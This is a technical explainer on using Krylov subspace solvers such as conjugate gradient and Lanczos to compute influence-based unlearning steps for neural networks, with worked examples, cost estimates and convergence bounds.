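# Krylov subspace methods for influence-based machine unlearning

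## Removing training data as a system of linear equations

Machine unlearning means removing the effect of certain training examples from a trained machine-learning model. Influence-based unlearning does this with a single computed change to the model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Computing that change requires solving a system of linear equations with one unknown per weight, so billions of unknowns for a large language model. Krylov subspace methods are iterative algorithms for systems of that size. They use only the products of the coefficient matrix with a sequence of vectors, not the matrix itself, and can often give a usable approximate solution long before the exact one. The best-known Krylov methods are conjugate gradient and the Lanczos method.

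The examples to remove form the forget set, and the rest of the training data forms the retain set. *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues, 2021) gives several reasons to remove data. European data protection law lets people demand the erasure of their personal data, which Warnecke and colleagues interpret as including data derived from it inside a model. Models also memorise things nobody meant them to keep, such as the credit card numbers from personal emails that turned up in a Google text-completion system. The obvious remedy is to train again from scratch on the retain set alone, and researchers judge unlearning methods against this retrained model. But retraining repeats all the computation of training to remove what may be a handful of examples, and Warnecke and colleagues add that privacy rules may forbid keeping the original data long enough to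 do it.

Exact unlearning produces a model equivalent to one retrained without the deleted data, but with less work. The usual method for neural networks is sharding, which splits the data into parts (shards), trains a separate sub-model on each, and combines their outputs. Only the sub-models whose shards contained data to forget are then retrained. Warnecke and colleagues calculate that with 20 shards, changes to as few as 150 examples are enough to affect every shard, so every sub-model has to be retrained. Sharding also has to be in place before training starts, and Bui, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to Cure Newton for Unlearning Neural Networks* that the ensemble takes a lot of storage and may perform worse than a single network.

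Influence-based methods are a form of approximate unlearning, which aims for a model that behaves much like the retrained one. For large language models, there is usually no retrained model to compare against. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) notes that full retraining is generally infeasible at that scale, so evaluators instead check whether the model still reproduces the forget set and whether it has kept everything else. A model can pass both checks and still differ from the one that retraining would have produced.

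### The Newton step

Suppose a model has a vector w of d weights and was trained on n examples, with n_f in the forget set and n_r in the retain set. Let L, L_f and L_r be the average losses over all the examples, the forget set and the retain set, where each example's loss includes any penalty on large weights. At the weights w\* where training ended, these averages have gradients g, g_f and g_r and Hessians H, H_f and H_r. A Hessian is the d-by-d matrix of second derivatives, which describes curvature, or how each component of the gradient changes as each weight changes.

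Retraining looks for the weights that minimise L_r. The Newton step replaces L_r near w\* by the quadratic function with the same value, slope and curvature there:

L_r(w\* + Δ) ≈ L_r(w\*) + g_rᵀΔ + ½ ΔᵀH_rΔ

If H_r is positive definite, meaning that the loss curves upward in every direction, this quadratic has a single minimum. It lies where the derivative with respect to Δ, which is g_r + H_rΔ, equals zero. So the unlearning step Δ solves

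H_r Δ = −g_r

and this is the system of linear equations, d of them in d unknowns.

A second form of the same step starts from the forget set. At a trained optimum the gradient over all the data is zero. That gradient is a weighted average of the other two, so n_r g_r + n_f g_f = 0, and therefore g_r = −(n_f/n_r) g_f. Substituting gives

Δ = +(n_f/n_r) H_r⁻¹ g_f

The update uses a plus sign, which is easy to get wrong. Ordinary training moves the weights against the gradient to lower the loss. Unlearning moves them along the forget set's gradient, adjusted for curvature, which raises the loss on the forget set if the step is small enough. With a minus sign, the procedure would train the model further on the data it was supposed to forget.

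The second form is attractive because computing g_f requires only the forget set, often a tiny share of the data, though the curvature still comes from the retain set. This form assumes that g is zero, but practitioners usually stop training a neural network before that point. The two forms then differ because the −g_r version adds a further step of ordinary training, equal to −(n/n_r) H_r⁻¹ g. For neural networks, experiments are needed to tell whether either version lands near the retrained model. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) shows that the step reproduces retraining exactly for least-squares regression, because the loss itself is quadratic.

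### The influence function

Statisticians developed the influence function in the 1970s to measure how much an estimate depends on single data points, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought it to deep learning. While the Newton step removes the forget examples outright, the influence function changes the weight of each one in the loss by a tiny amount ε and measures how fast the optimum moves.

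The new optimum minimises L plus ε times the summed loss of the forget set, so its gradient there must be zero. Differentiating that condition with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

H (dw/dε) + n_f g_f = 0, so dw/dε = −n_f H⁻¹ g_f

Every example starts with weight 1/n in the average. Removing the forget set means setting ε to −1/n, and extending the straight line that far gives the influence step:

Δ = +(n_f/n) H⁻¹ g_f

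When written with sums instead of averages, the Newton and influence steps differ only in the matrix they invert. The Newton step multiplies the vector n_f g_f by the inverse of n_r H_r, the total curvature of the retained examples. The influence step multiplies the same vector by the inverse of n H, the total curvature of all the examples, including those being removed. The influence step is a first-order estimate because it ignores the change in curvature from removing the data.

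Estimating a mean shows how the Newton and influence steps differ. The mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 is 4, which is the m that minimises the average of ½(m − x)² over the four numbers. Each number contributes a gradient of m − x and a second derivative of 1, so the full and retained Hessians are both 1. At m = 4, the gradient for the 10 is 4 − 10 = −6. The Newton step for removing the 10 is (1/3) × (−6) = −2, which moves the estimate to 2, exactly the mean of 1, 2 and 3. The influence step is (1/4) × (−6) = −1.5, which moves it to 2.5. With the wrong sign, the Newton step would move the estimate to 6, towards the removed 10.

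The influence step falls short here by a quarter, which is the fraction of the data removed. If one number were removed from a thousand, the shortfall would be a tenth of a percent. In real models the shortfall depends on more than the fraction removed. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, trained logistic regressions on five datasets and removed 1,700 different groups from each, between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples at a time. Influence functions ranked the groups well, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 between predicted and actual effects, but they tended to underestimate how much removal changed the model. The Newton step's estimates were much closer to the actual effects. A good ranking is enough to identify which data mattered most, but unlearning also requires an accurate estimate of the size of the change.

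*On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) derives how the two errors scale for logistic regression on Gaussian data. When the forget set is random, the Newton step's error scales as n_f d/n², while the gap between the two steps scales as √(n_f d) (n_f + d)/n². Ignoring constants and logarithms, the influence function's error is therefore about ten times the Newton step's when the model has a hundred times as many weights as there are examples to remove. The proof assumes that n_f and d are both far below √n, which does not hold for a neural network with more weights than training examples. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) argues that in high dimensions, removing even a single example can take at least two Newton steps.

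People who use influence functions to explain predictions have a good reason to accept the larger error. They consider thousands of possible removals and can reuse one inverse of H for all of them, while the Newton step needs a new inverse for each. This advantage mostly disappears in unlearning with an iterative solver, because the solver never forms an inverse and each new forget set has a new g_f, which requires solving a new system with either Hessian.

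Comparing formulas across papers takes some care:

- Koh and Liang define influence as the effect of adding weight to an example, so their formula begins with a minus sign, which cancels against the −1/n of removal.
- Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, sum the losses instead of averaging them, and the factor n_f/n_r drops out.
- Guo and colleagues use the Hessian of the retained data and still call the result the influence function.
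- Bui and colleagues print a minus sign in their Newton update and leave it out of the damped version.

### Multiplying by a matrix too large to store

All of this is easy to compute for a small model. One of the logistic regressions that Koh and Liang tested had 7,840 weights, so its Hessian has about 61 million entries and fits in 250 megabytes. But the number of entries grows with the square of the number of weights. At 7 billion weights, a modest size for a language model, H has 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries. Storing them as 32-bit numbers would take about 196 exabytes, compared with 28 gigabytes for the weights themselves. Because H is symmetric, storing half of it would be enough, but that is still infeasible. Inverting it by standard methods would take on the order of d³ operations, or roughly 10²⁹.

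Unlearning needs only the vector x that solves Hx = g for one particular g, not the full inverse Hessian. This x is called an inverse-Hessian-vector product. From here on, H stands for whichever Hessian the method uses, and g for the right-hand side, including its sign and scale factor. An algorithm can search for x using only Hessian-vector products, H times some vector v, which take little compute.

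Hessian-vector products take little computation because Hv is just the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights w move in the direction v. One could estimate it by computing the gradient at w and at w + rv for some small number r, subtracting, and dividing by r. But if r is large the estimate is crude, and if r is tiny, subtracting two nearly equal vectors loses precision. Pearlmutter (1994), in *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian*, eliminated r by differentiating the gradient calculation itself, line by line, in the direction v. This computes the rate of change of each intermediate quantity along v, and the rates for the final gradient are the entries of Hv. The result is exact apart from rounding, and the method never forms a d-by-d matrix. Pearlmutter notes that Werbos and Møller had independently found the same algorithm for backpropagation.

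Automatic differentiation software, which computes derivatives by applying the chain rule to a program's elementary operations, now does this in a line or two of code. Carrying a companion for every quantity roughly doubles the work, so in theory a Hessian-vector product takes about as much computation as two gradients. Dagréou, Ablin and colleagues timed it on a ResNet image network and two transformers in *How to compute Hessian-vector products?*, an ICLR Blogpost. In the JAX library, a product took two to three times as long as a gradient. In PyTorch, it took four to five times as long on the transformers, possibly because the relevant part of that library was still new and they could not compile it. The time also grew in proportion to the number of examples in the batch.

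H is an average over training examples, so computing an exact product with it requires visiting every example. A training pass computes one gradient per example, and an exact Hessian-vector product takes about twice as much computation. For a small classifier trained over hundreds of passes, a few dozen products still take much less computation than retraining. But a language model may see most of its data only once, so one exact product over the full training set would take about twice as much computation as the retraining that unlearning is meant to avoid. At that scale, the products have to be computed from a sample of the data.

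### Curvature that a solver can use

The derivation of the Newton step assumed a positive definite Hessian, but the loss of a neural network is often flat or curves downward in some directions. Two standard fixes modify the Hessian before the system is solved.

One option is to replace H with the Gauss-Newton matrix. The Hessian of a network's loss is the sum of two parts. The first comes from the curvature of the loss as a function of the network's outputs. For each example it is JᵀAJ, where J holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights and A holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. The second part comes from the curvature of the outputs as a function of the weights. The Gauss-Newton matrix keeps only the first part, averaged over the examples. When the loss is convex in the outputs, as squared error and cross-entropy are, A has no negative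 eigenvalues, so neither does the Gauss-Newton matrix. Its product with a vector can be computed without forming the matrix, by multiplying the vector by J, then by A, then by Jᵀ.

It can still have eigenvalues of zero. Damping adds a positive number γ to every eigenvalue, so the system becomes (H + γI)x = g, where I is the identity matrix. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the solution divides the matching component of g by λ + γ instead of by λ. With γ = 0.01, the step along a direction of eigenvalue 10 shrinks by about 0.1%, while the step along a direction of eigenvalue 0.001 shrinks to one eleventh of its size. If H has negative eigenvalues, γ must exceed the absolute value of the most negative one to make the matrix positive definite. Koh and Liang used γ = 0.01 for a small convolutional network that had not finished converging, and their predictions of how the loss would change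 after removing single examples still had a correlation of 0.86 with the changes measured after further training without those examples. However, the damped system is slightly different from the original one, and choosing γ well is a separate problem.

Damping also makes the system easier to solve. The usual measure of difficulty is the condition number κ, which for a positive definite matrix is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest. If the eigenvalues run from 0.001 to 100, κ is 100,000, and a small relative error in g can cause a relative error in x up to 100,000 times as large. Adding γ = 0.1 to each eigenvalue reduces κ to about 990.

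## How conjugate gradient and Lanczos build an approximate solution

A solver can use H only by multiplying it by vectors, and the obvious vector to start with is g. (H here already includes enough damping to be positive definite, except where γ appears separately.) Multiplying g by H gives Hg, multiplying again gives H²g, and k − 1 products give the k vectors g, Hg, H²g and so on. All the combinations of these vectors make up the Krylov subspace:

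K_k(H, g) = all vectors of the form c₀g + c₁Hg + c₂H²g + … + c_{k−1}H^{k−1}g

Here c₀ to c_{k−1} can be any numbers. The subspace is named after Aleksey Krylov, a Russian naval engineer who published the idea in 1931. Conjugate gradient and the Lanczos method both choose x from this subspace, so they choose k numbers instead of d.

### A polynomial in place of the inverse

Every vector in the Krylov subspace has the form φ(H)g, where φ is a polynomial of degree less than k. φ(H) can approximate H⁻¹ because both matrices scale each component of g along the eigenvectors of H. Multiplying by H scales the component with eigenvalue λ by λ, so φ(H) scales it by φ(λ), while H⁻¹ scales it by 1/λ. The polynomial therefore gives the exact solution if φ(λ) = 1/λ at every eigenvalue, regardless of its values elsewhere.

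Suppose the eigenvalues of H are 100, 10 and 1. The parabola through (100, 0.01), (10, 0.1) and (1, 1) is φ(λ) = 1.11 − 0.111λ + 0.001λ², so H⁻¹ is exactly 1.11I − 0.111H + 0.001H². Applying the inverse to any vector therefore takes only two multiplications by H. The same formula works for a matrix with a million rows if these are its only distinct eigenvalues. Chen (2024), in *The Lanczos algorithm for matrix functions*, proves that the Krylov subspace stops growing when k reaches the number of distinct eigenvalues whose eigenspaces contain a nonzero component of g. By then it contains the exact solution.

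A neural network's Hessian has far too many distinct eigenvalues for that, so φ can only approximate 1/λ. In the residual, g − Hφ(H)g, each eigenvector component of g is multiplied by π(λ) = 1 − λφ(λ), which should be close to zero if the approximation is good. But π(0) = 1 for any φ. When the eigenvalues are widely spread, a low-degree polynomial that starts at 1 cannot fall almost to zero by the smallest eigenvalue and also stay small up to the largest. The components of x in directions of low curvature therefore tend to become accurate last.

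### Conjugate gradient, line by line

Conjugate gradient finds a good polynomial without computing any eigenvalues. Magnus Hestenes in Los Angeles and Eduard Stiefel in Zurich developed it independently. They presented it jointly in *Methods of Conjugate Gradients for Solving Linear Systems* (1952), where they noted that Cornelius Lanczos had developed a closely related routine.

The method keeps a current solution x, a residual r and a search direction p. It starts with x = 0, r = g and p = g, then repeats six lines:

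1. **q = Hp.** This is the only line that uses the Hessian, and it costs one Hessian-vector product.
2. **α = rᵀr / pᵀq.** This number is the step length. Along the line x + αp the error is a parabola in α, and this value is its lowest point.
3. **x ← x + αp.** The solution moves along the search direction.
4. **r ← r − αq.** The result equals g − Hx for the new x, so the residual needs no second product.
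5. **β = (new rᵀr) / (old rᵀr).** This number sets how much of the old direction to keep.
6. **p ← r + βp.** The new direction is the new residual plus β times the old direction.

With β = 0, each move would follow the residual. This is steepest descent, in which later moves partly undo earlier ones. The β term prevents this by making the new direction conjugate to the old one, meaning that p_newᵀ H p_old = 0. A move along the new direction then leaves x at the best position along the old one. Hestenes and Stiefel proved that this single correction makes every direction conjugate to all the earlier ones, and that the residuals are all perpendicular to one another. A d-dimensional space can contain at most d nonzero perpendicular vectors, so without rounding error the method finishes in at most d iterations.

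After k iterations, conjugate gradient has found the vector x in K_k(H, g) that minimises (x\* − x)ᵀH(x\* − x), where x\* is the exact solution. The square root of this quantity is the energy norm of the error, and half of it is the amount by which ½xᵀHx − gᵀx exceeds its minimum. With H = H_r and g = −g_r, ½xᵀHx − gᵀx is the Newton step's quadratic model of the retain set's loss, apart from a constant. (With damping, it also includes a penalty of ½γ‖x‖².) So stopping early gives the weight change with the lowest modelled loss in the subspace, which need not be the one closest to the full Newton step. An error along an eigenvector counts in proportion to its eigenvalue, so a large error in a nearly flat direction adds little.

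For example, let H be the diagonal matrix with entries 100, 10 and 1, and let g = (1, 1, 1). The solution of Hx = g is (0.01, 0.1, 1).

In the first iteration, Hp = (100, 10, 1), so pᵀHp = 111 and α = 3/111 ≈ 0.027. All three coordinates of x become 0.027. The new residual is (−1.703, 0.730, 0.973), which gives β ≈ 1.459 and a new direction of (−0.243, 2.189, 2.432). This direction is conjugate to the old one because (100 × −0.243) + (10 × 2.189) + (1 × 2.432) is zero, apart from rounding. The next step length is about 0.073, and the last is 0.505.

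| Iterations | x | Squared energy-norm error | Distance to solution | Length of residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 1.110 | 1.005 | 1.732 |
| 1 | (0.027, 0.027, 0.027) | 1.029 | 0.976 | 2.092 |
| 2 | (0.009, 0.187, 0.205) | 0.708 | 0.800 | 1.184 |
| 3 | (0.010, 0.100, 1.000) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The low-curvature coordinate converges last. After two iterations it has reached only a fifth of its final value, while the high-curvature coordinate is within 8% of its final value. The whole step has 28% of its final length, so if this were an unlearning step, most of the change to the weights would still be missing.

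The delay comes from the low degree of the early polynomials. After one iteration φ is a constant, so it multiplies all three components by the same number. Setting that number to 1 would make the last coordinate correct, but it would also make the first 1 instead of 0.01 and raise the squared energy-norm error from 1.11 to about 106. After two iterations φ is the straight line 0.2072 − 0.00198λ, which is close to 1/λ at 100 but not at 10 or 1. Matching 1/λ at all three values requires a parabola, which is available after the third iteration.

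The residual grows in the first iteration even though x gets closer to the solution. Hestenes and Stiefel proved that the distance to the solution falls at every step, but they also showed how to construct systems where the residual grows at every step except the last. The residual is the only one of the three errors a program can compute directly, because the others require knowing x\*, but a rise in it doesn't by itself mean the method is failing.

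*Causal Unlearning in Collaborative Optimization* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar et al., 2026) uses the same loop, with k = 10 and γ = 0.01, to remove one participant's data from a model that several participants trained together. Its algorithm sets g to the gradient of the forget set's loss and then subtracts the solution from the weights, whereas the Newton step adds it, so anyone copying the algorithm should check the sign.

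### The Lanczos method

The Lanczos method first builds a set of coordinates for the Krylov subspace and then solves a small system in those coordinates. The vectors g, Hg and H²g would make poor coordinate axes, because repeated multiplication turns them all towards the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. In the example, H²g = (10,000, 100, 1) already lies almost exactly along the first axis. Lanczos instead builds an orthonormal basis, a set of perpendicular vectors of length 1, starting with v₁ = g/‖g‖. Each step multiplies the newest vector by H, subtracts the parts that lie along the last two basis vectors, and rescales the remainder to length 1:

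b_j v_{j+1} = Hv_j − a_j v_j − b_{j−1} v_{j−1}

Here a_j = v_jᵀHv_j, b_j is the length of the right-hand side, and the last term is absent in the first step.

Subtracting along the two most recent vectors is enough because H is symmetric. Symmetry makes the inner product of Hv_j with an older vector v_i equal to the inner product of v_j with Hv_i. Hv_i is a combination of v₁ to v_{i+1}, which are all perpendicular to v_j when i + 1 is less than j, so the inner product is zero. The Arnoldi method, which also handles nonsymmetric matrices, subtracts along every earlier vector.

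After k steps, the basis vectors form the columns of a d-by-k matrix V_k. The numbers a_j and b_j form a k-by-k matrix T_k, with the a_j on the diagonal, the b_j directly above and below it, and zeros elsewhere. This tridiagonal matrix equals V_kᵀHV_k, so it describes the curvature within the subspace.

Any x in the subspace is V_k c for some list c of k numbers. Since g = ‖g‖v₁, substituting V_k c into ½xᵀHx − gᵀx gives ½cᵀT_k c − ‖g‖c₁. The minimum is where T_k c = ‖g‖e₁, with e₁ = (1, 0, …, 0), so the approximate solution is

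x_k = ‖g‖ V_k T_k⁻¹ e₁

Conjugate gradient minimises the same expression over the same subspace. For a positive definite H there is only one minimum, so the two methods give the same x_k.

In the example, T₂ has 37 and 67.65 on its diagonal and 44.70 off the diagonal. Solving the two-by-two system gives c = (0.232, −0.153), and V₂c is (0.009, 0.187, 0.205), the same as the second conjugate gradient iterate. The eigenvalues of T₂ are 99.6 and 5.07. The first is close to the true eigenvalue of 100, while the second lies between the other two true eigenvalues, 10 and 1. Chen shows that the polynomial φ always equals 1/λ at the eigenvalues of T_k. Here φ is the line 0.2072 − 0.00198λ, which meets the curve 1/λ at 99.6 and 5.07.

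The two methods can behave differently outside this ideal case. If H has negative eigenvalues, T_k may not be invertible at some step, a problem that the related method MINRES avoids. Rounding errors also gradually make the basis vectors less perpendicular.

### Gradient descent searches the same subspace

Gradient descent can also minimise ½xᵀHx − gᵀx. With a fixed step size η, it repeats x ← x + η(g − Hx). Starting from x = 0, the first step gives ηg, the second gives 2ηg − η²Hg, and after k steps

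x_k = η [I + (I − ηH) + (I − ηH)² + … + (I − ηH)^{k−1}] g

This is a combination of g, Hg and so on up to H^{k−1}g, so it lies in the same Krylov subspace. It is also the first k terms of the Neumann series, the matrix version of the geometric series, which converges to H⁻¹g if η is positive and less than 2/λ_max, where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of H. So full-data gradient descent started from zero and a truncated Neumann series are the same calculation. If the loss were exactly quadratic, fine-tuning the original model on the whole retain set would be the same calculation too, with g = −g_r.

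Neither method can find a better solution in the subspace than conjugate gradient does after the same number of steps, and the difference can be large. After k steps with a fixed step size η, the error in each component of the solution is a fraction |1 − ηλ|^k of that component. In the example, conjugate gradient is exact after three steps, while a fixed step size of η = 0.01 gives (0.010, 0.027, 0.030). The last coordinate needs 459 steps to come within 1% of its value. Even 2/101, the fixed step size with the best worst-case error, takes 231 steps to bring every coordinate within 1%. Gradient descent uses the same η in every step, while conjugate gradient computes a new α and β in each iteration from the products it already has.

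Conjugate gradient requires H to stay the same throughout the solve. If each product with H used a different sample of the training data, the directions would no longer be conjugate, so a program that samples the data has to use the same sample for every product. LiSSA, the sampled form of the Neumann series, can draw new data at every step.

### Memory

Conjugate gradient stores four vectors of length d (x, r, p and Hp). For a model with 7 billion weights, each vector takes 28 GB, so the four take 112 GB, in addition to the weights and the working memory for the Hessian-vector product. A stored Lanczos basis has k vectors of the same length, which take 280 GB for k = 10 and 5.6 TB for k = 200. *Stability of the Lanczos Method for Matrix Function Approximation* (2017) describes the saving from not storing the basis as a reduction from order kd to order d.

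Conjugate gradient can discard the old vectors because T_k is tridiagonal. Chen derives this by writing T_k as a lower-triangular matrix times its transpose. The triangular matrix has nonzero entries only on the diagonal and just below it, so the next search direction depends only on the newest Lanczos vector and the previous direction. Lanczos can also save memory by running twice. The first run records T_k, and the second regenerates the basis vectors one at a time and adds them into x. This takes nearly twice as many Hessian-vector products.

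The two methods take about the same time for one solve because both spend most of it on matrix-vector products. *Hessian Surgery* (2026) ran Lanczos on ResNet-50, an image network with about 23 million weights. One product over 128 images took about five seconds on a laptop-class processor. At that rate, the products for 200 iterations of either method would take about 17 minutes. There is little reason to store the Lanczos basis for a single solve with a known damping value.

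### Reusing a stored basis

A stored Lanczos basis can be reused to try different amounts of damping. Multiplying v by H + γI gives Hv + γv, and the γv term adds nothing new to the subspace. As *Bigraphical Matérn-Whittle (BMW) Processes for Fast Inference of Big Multivariate Spatial Data* (2026) points out for a problem in spatial statistics, the basis stays the same and T_k becomes T_k + γI. After one run on the undamped Hessian, the approximate solution for any γ that keeps the system positive definite is ‖g‖V_k(T_k + γI)⁻¹e₁. Someone choosing γ for an unlearning step could compare twenty values without any more Hessian-vector products.

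A new deletion request is harder to handle because it changes g, and the stored subspace was built from the old g. Suppose the two-vector basis from the example is stored and the next request has g = (0, 0, 1), whose solution is also (0, 0, 1). The best approximation in the stored subspace, measured in the energy norm, is about (−0.001, 0.098, 0.108). A new conjugate gradient run would find the exact solution in one iteration.

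If several requests arrive together, the simplest approach is to add their gradients and solve once, since H⁻¹(g₁ + g₂) = H⁻¹g₁ + H⁻¹g₂. When each request needs its own answer, block Lanczos can build one basis from several starting vectors, as *Randomized block-Krylov subspace methods for low-rank approximation of matrix functions* (2025) describes. With ℓ starting vectors, each step takes up to ℓ matrix-vector products and adds up to ℓ basis vectors. *Optimized solver algorithms for computing Tr(A^{-1})* (2026) instead reuses the polynomial from one solve for further right-hand sides. Later solves then skip the inner products, but each iteration still needs at least one matrix-vector product. For neural networks, those products take most of the computing time, so the saving would be small.

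Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Influence Functions*, designed a basis that did not depend on any particular g. They wanted to trace predictions back to training examples, which means computing influence for a very large number of gradients on one fixed model. Running LiSSA again for each example was too slow. Their method had four stages:

1. Start from a random vector, which almost certainly has a component along every eigenvector, and run 200 Arnoldi iterations, typically using 512 training examples per Hessian-vector product.
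2. Find the eigenvalues of the resulting small matrix and keep those largest in absolute value, usually between 10 and 100 of them.
3. Store the corresponding approximate eigenvectors of H.
4. For each new example, compute the gradient's components along the stored eigenvectors and divide each by its eigenvalue.

*Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024) notes that Arnoldi is the same as Lanczos when the matrix is symmetric, as a Hessian is. The fourth stage can use forward-mode differentiation, which computes the gradient's component along a given direction without storing the gradient.

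Schioppa and colleagues tested the method by looking for mislabelled training examples, which they assumed have an unusually large influence on their own loss. On a digit classifier with 800,000 weights, LiSSA took 4,900 seconds to score the examples, while their method took 1.9 seconds with 100 eigenvectors. The Arnoldi run took another 353 seconds, so the overall speed-up for this one batch was about 14-fold. The thousandfold speed-ups in the paper depend on reusing the Arnoldi basis many times.

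Accuracy varied with the task. On the digit classifier, the method's average precision (a score out of 100 for ranking the mislabelled examples first) was 92.9, against 95.0 for LiSSA. Projecting gradients onto 100 random directions, which uses no curvature, scored 93.9. On a translation model, where 256 of 4,096 sentence pairs had scrambled translations, projecting onto ten eigenvectors scored 47.8, against 31.3 for ten random directions. The method also filtered 100 million noisy sentence pairs from the web. A model trained on the 10% with the lowest self-influence reached a BLEU translation score of 30.8, compared with 28.6 for random projection and 17.8 for training on all the pairs.

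The largest model was a vision transformer with 300 million weights. The Arnoldi run took 15 hours on a four-core TPU and had to store its vectors in the host computer's memory because the TPU had too little. Two hundred 32-bit vectors of that length take 240 GB. Fine-tuning had left the network at a saddle point, where the loss curves downward in some directions, so the researchers dropped the negative eigenvalues. With ten directions and all the weights, random projection again scored slightly higher than Arnoldi, 59.0 to 57.0.

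*Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) later used the same design with a 200-step basis and about 50 directions. For language models, *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) instead approximated the curvature using small matrices.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that this method keeps the directions that H⁻¹ amplifies least, because the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues in H have the smallest in H⁻¹. This weakness matters more for unlearning than for finding mislabelled data. In the three-eigenvalue example, keeping the top two eigenvectors gives (0.01, 0.1, 0), which is a tenth as long as the full step and omits its largest coordinate. Two conjugate gradient iterations recover a fifth of that coordinate, because they start from g itself.

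Schioppa and colleagues had a reasonable argument for dropping the small eigenvalues. They showed that noise in the estimate of H causes variance in the solution along each eigenvector proportional to 1/λ², so the flattest directions are also the least reliable. On a network small enough to compute the exact Hessian, their method found mislabelled examples better than the exact inverse did once it kept enough eigenvectors, which they attributed to eigenvalues near zero distorting the exact inverse. They also tried to find the smallest eigenvalues directly by running Arnoldi on H⁻¹, which required a 50-step LiSSA solve at each iteration. Using these eigenvalues raised the digit classifier's score from 84.0 to 91.9 with ten eigenvectors but made no real difference with 100.

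Unlearning also makes a stored basis outdated. A tool that explains predictions can query the same model indefinitely, but every deletion changes the weights and the retain set, and therefore the Hessian. A basis computed before the first deletion may still be accurate enough after a few small ones, but it eventually has to be recomputed, which takes another 200 Hessian-vector products in Schioppa and colleagues' method.

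## How many iterations are enough

On a neural network, conjugate gradient has to stop long before it reaches the exact solution, so the choice of k sets both the price of an unlearning step and its accuracy. The standard guide is a worst-case bound that depends only on k and the condition number κ:

‖x\* − x_k‖_H / ‖x\*‖_H ≤ 2 ((√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1))^k

Here x\* is the exact solution, x_k is the result of k iterations, and ‖·‖_H is the energy norm.

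The polynomial π that multiplies the residual's components also multiplies the error's, so after k iterations a fraction π(λ) of the error remains along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ. Since conjugate gradient finds the best π of degree k, any other polynomial of that degree with π(0) = 1 gives an upper limit on the error. Chen derives the bound from a rescaled Chebyshev polynomial, which has the smallest possible maximum absolute value between the smallest and largest eigenvalues.

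Solving the bound for k gives a number of iterations that is certain to be enough:

| Condition number κ | For 10% error | For 1% error | For 0.1% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 | 27 | 38 |
| 10,000 | 150 | 265 | 381 |
| 20,001 | 212 | 375 | 538 |

The last row describes a matrix with eigenvalues from 0 to 200 and damping of γ = 0.01. For an error of 1%, k is about 2.65√κ, and each further tenfold cut in the error adds about 1.15√κ. Gradient descent needs many more iterations because its count grows with κ rather than √κ. With the best fixed step size, it takes about 23,000 steps to reach 1% error at κ = 10,000.

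Ten iterations at κ = 100 guarantee only that the error is below 27%. At κ = 10,000 the formula gives more than 100%, so it guarantees nothing. Mahdavi and colleagues stop after ten iterations with damping γ = 0.01, where κ is as low as 100 only if the largest eigenvalue is about 1.

In the last row, raising γ from 0.01 to 0.1 reduces the number of iterations from 375 to 119. Without a reduction like this, the method may not be worth using. Each exact product takes about as much computation as two training passes, so 375 iterations would take about as much as 750 passes. If the original training took 200 passes, retraining would take less computation.

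### A few large eigenvalues cost little

Conjugate gradient can finish in far fewer iterations than the bound suggests. In the three-eigenvalue example, κ = 100 and the bound gives 27 iterations, but three were enough. The bound uses a Chebyshev polynomial that has to be small everywhere between 1 and 100, while conjugate gradient only needs a polynomial that is small at the eigenvalues. Chen therefore warns against treating the condition number as a measure of speed.

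Neural-network Hessians tend to have a few large eigenvalues and a great many near zero, and this arrangement suits conjugate gradient. Suppose ℓ of the eigenvalues are much larger than the rest. A polynomial can deal with one of them, say λ₁, through the factor 1 − λ/λ₁. The factor is zero at λ₁ and between 0 and 1 at all smaller eigenvalues, so it removes the error along one eigenvector without increasing it along those with lower curvature. Each such factor uses up one degree, which means one iteration. The other k − ℓ degrees are free for the remaining eigenvalues, and Chen obtains the bound

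‖x\* − x_k‖_H / ‖x\*‖_H ≤ 2 exp(−2(k − ℓ)/√κ′)

where κ′ is the largest of the remaining eigenvalues divided by the smallest.

If ten eigenvalues of the matrix in the last row of the table lie between 20 and 200 and all the others lie between 0 and 1, then κ′ is 101 with γ = 0.01. Reaching 1% error takes 27 iterations for the smaller eigenvalues and ten more for the large ones, so 37 iterations are enough instead of 375.

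Eigenvalues far below γ don't slow the solve much either, because damping moves them all close to γ, where they act almost like a single eigenvalue. If all but the ten large eigenvalues were between 0 and 0.01, κ′ would be 2 and 14 iterations would be enough. A solve is slow when eigenvalues are scattered over several orders of magnitude between γ and the large separate ones.

Rounding errors cancel some of this saving. According to *Towards understanding CG and GMRES through examples* (2022), conjugate gradient in finite precision behaves much like exact conjugate gradient on a larger matrix, in which a tight cluster replaces each eigenvalue. The method can need more than one iteration to handle a cluster around a large isolated eigenvalue, so rounding delays convergence most for the matrices that benefit most in exact arithmetic.

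A short Lanczos run shows roughly which case applies. After k steps, the eigenvalues of the tridiagonal matrix T_k always lie between the smallest and largest eigenvalues of H. The largest usually converge first, so ten or twenty steps tend to give good estimates of the largest eigenvalue of H and any others well separated from the rest. Estimates of the smallest eigenvalue are less reliable. In the example, T₂ has eigenvalues of 99.6 and 5.07, which suggest a condition number of about 20 when the true value is 100. With a damped Gauss-Newton matrix, γ is a safer estimate of the smallest eigenvalue, because no eigenvalue can be lower.

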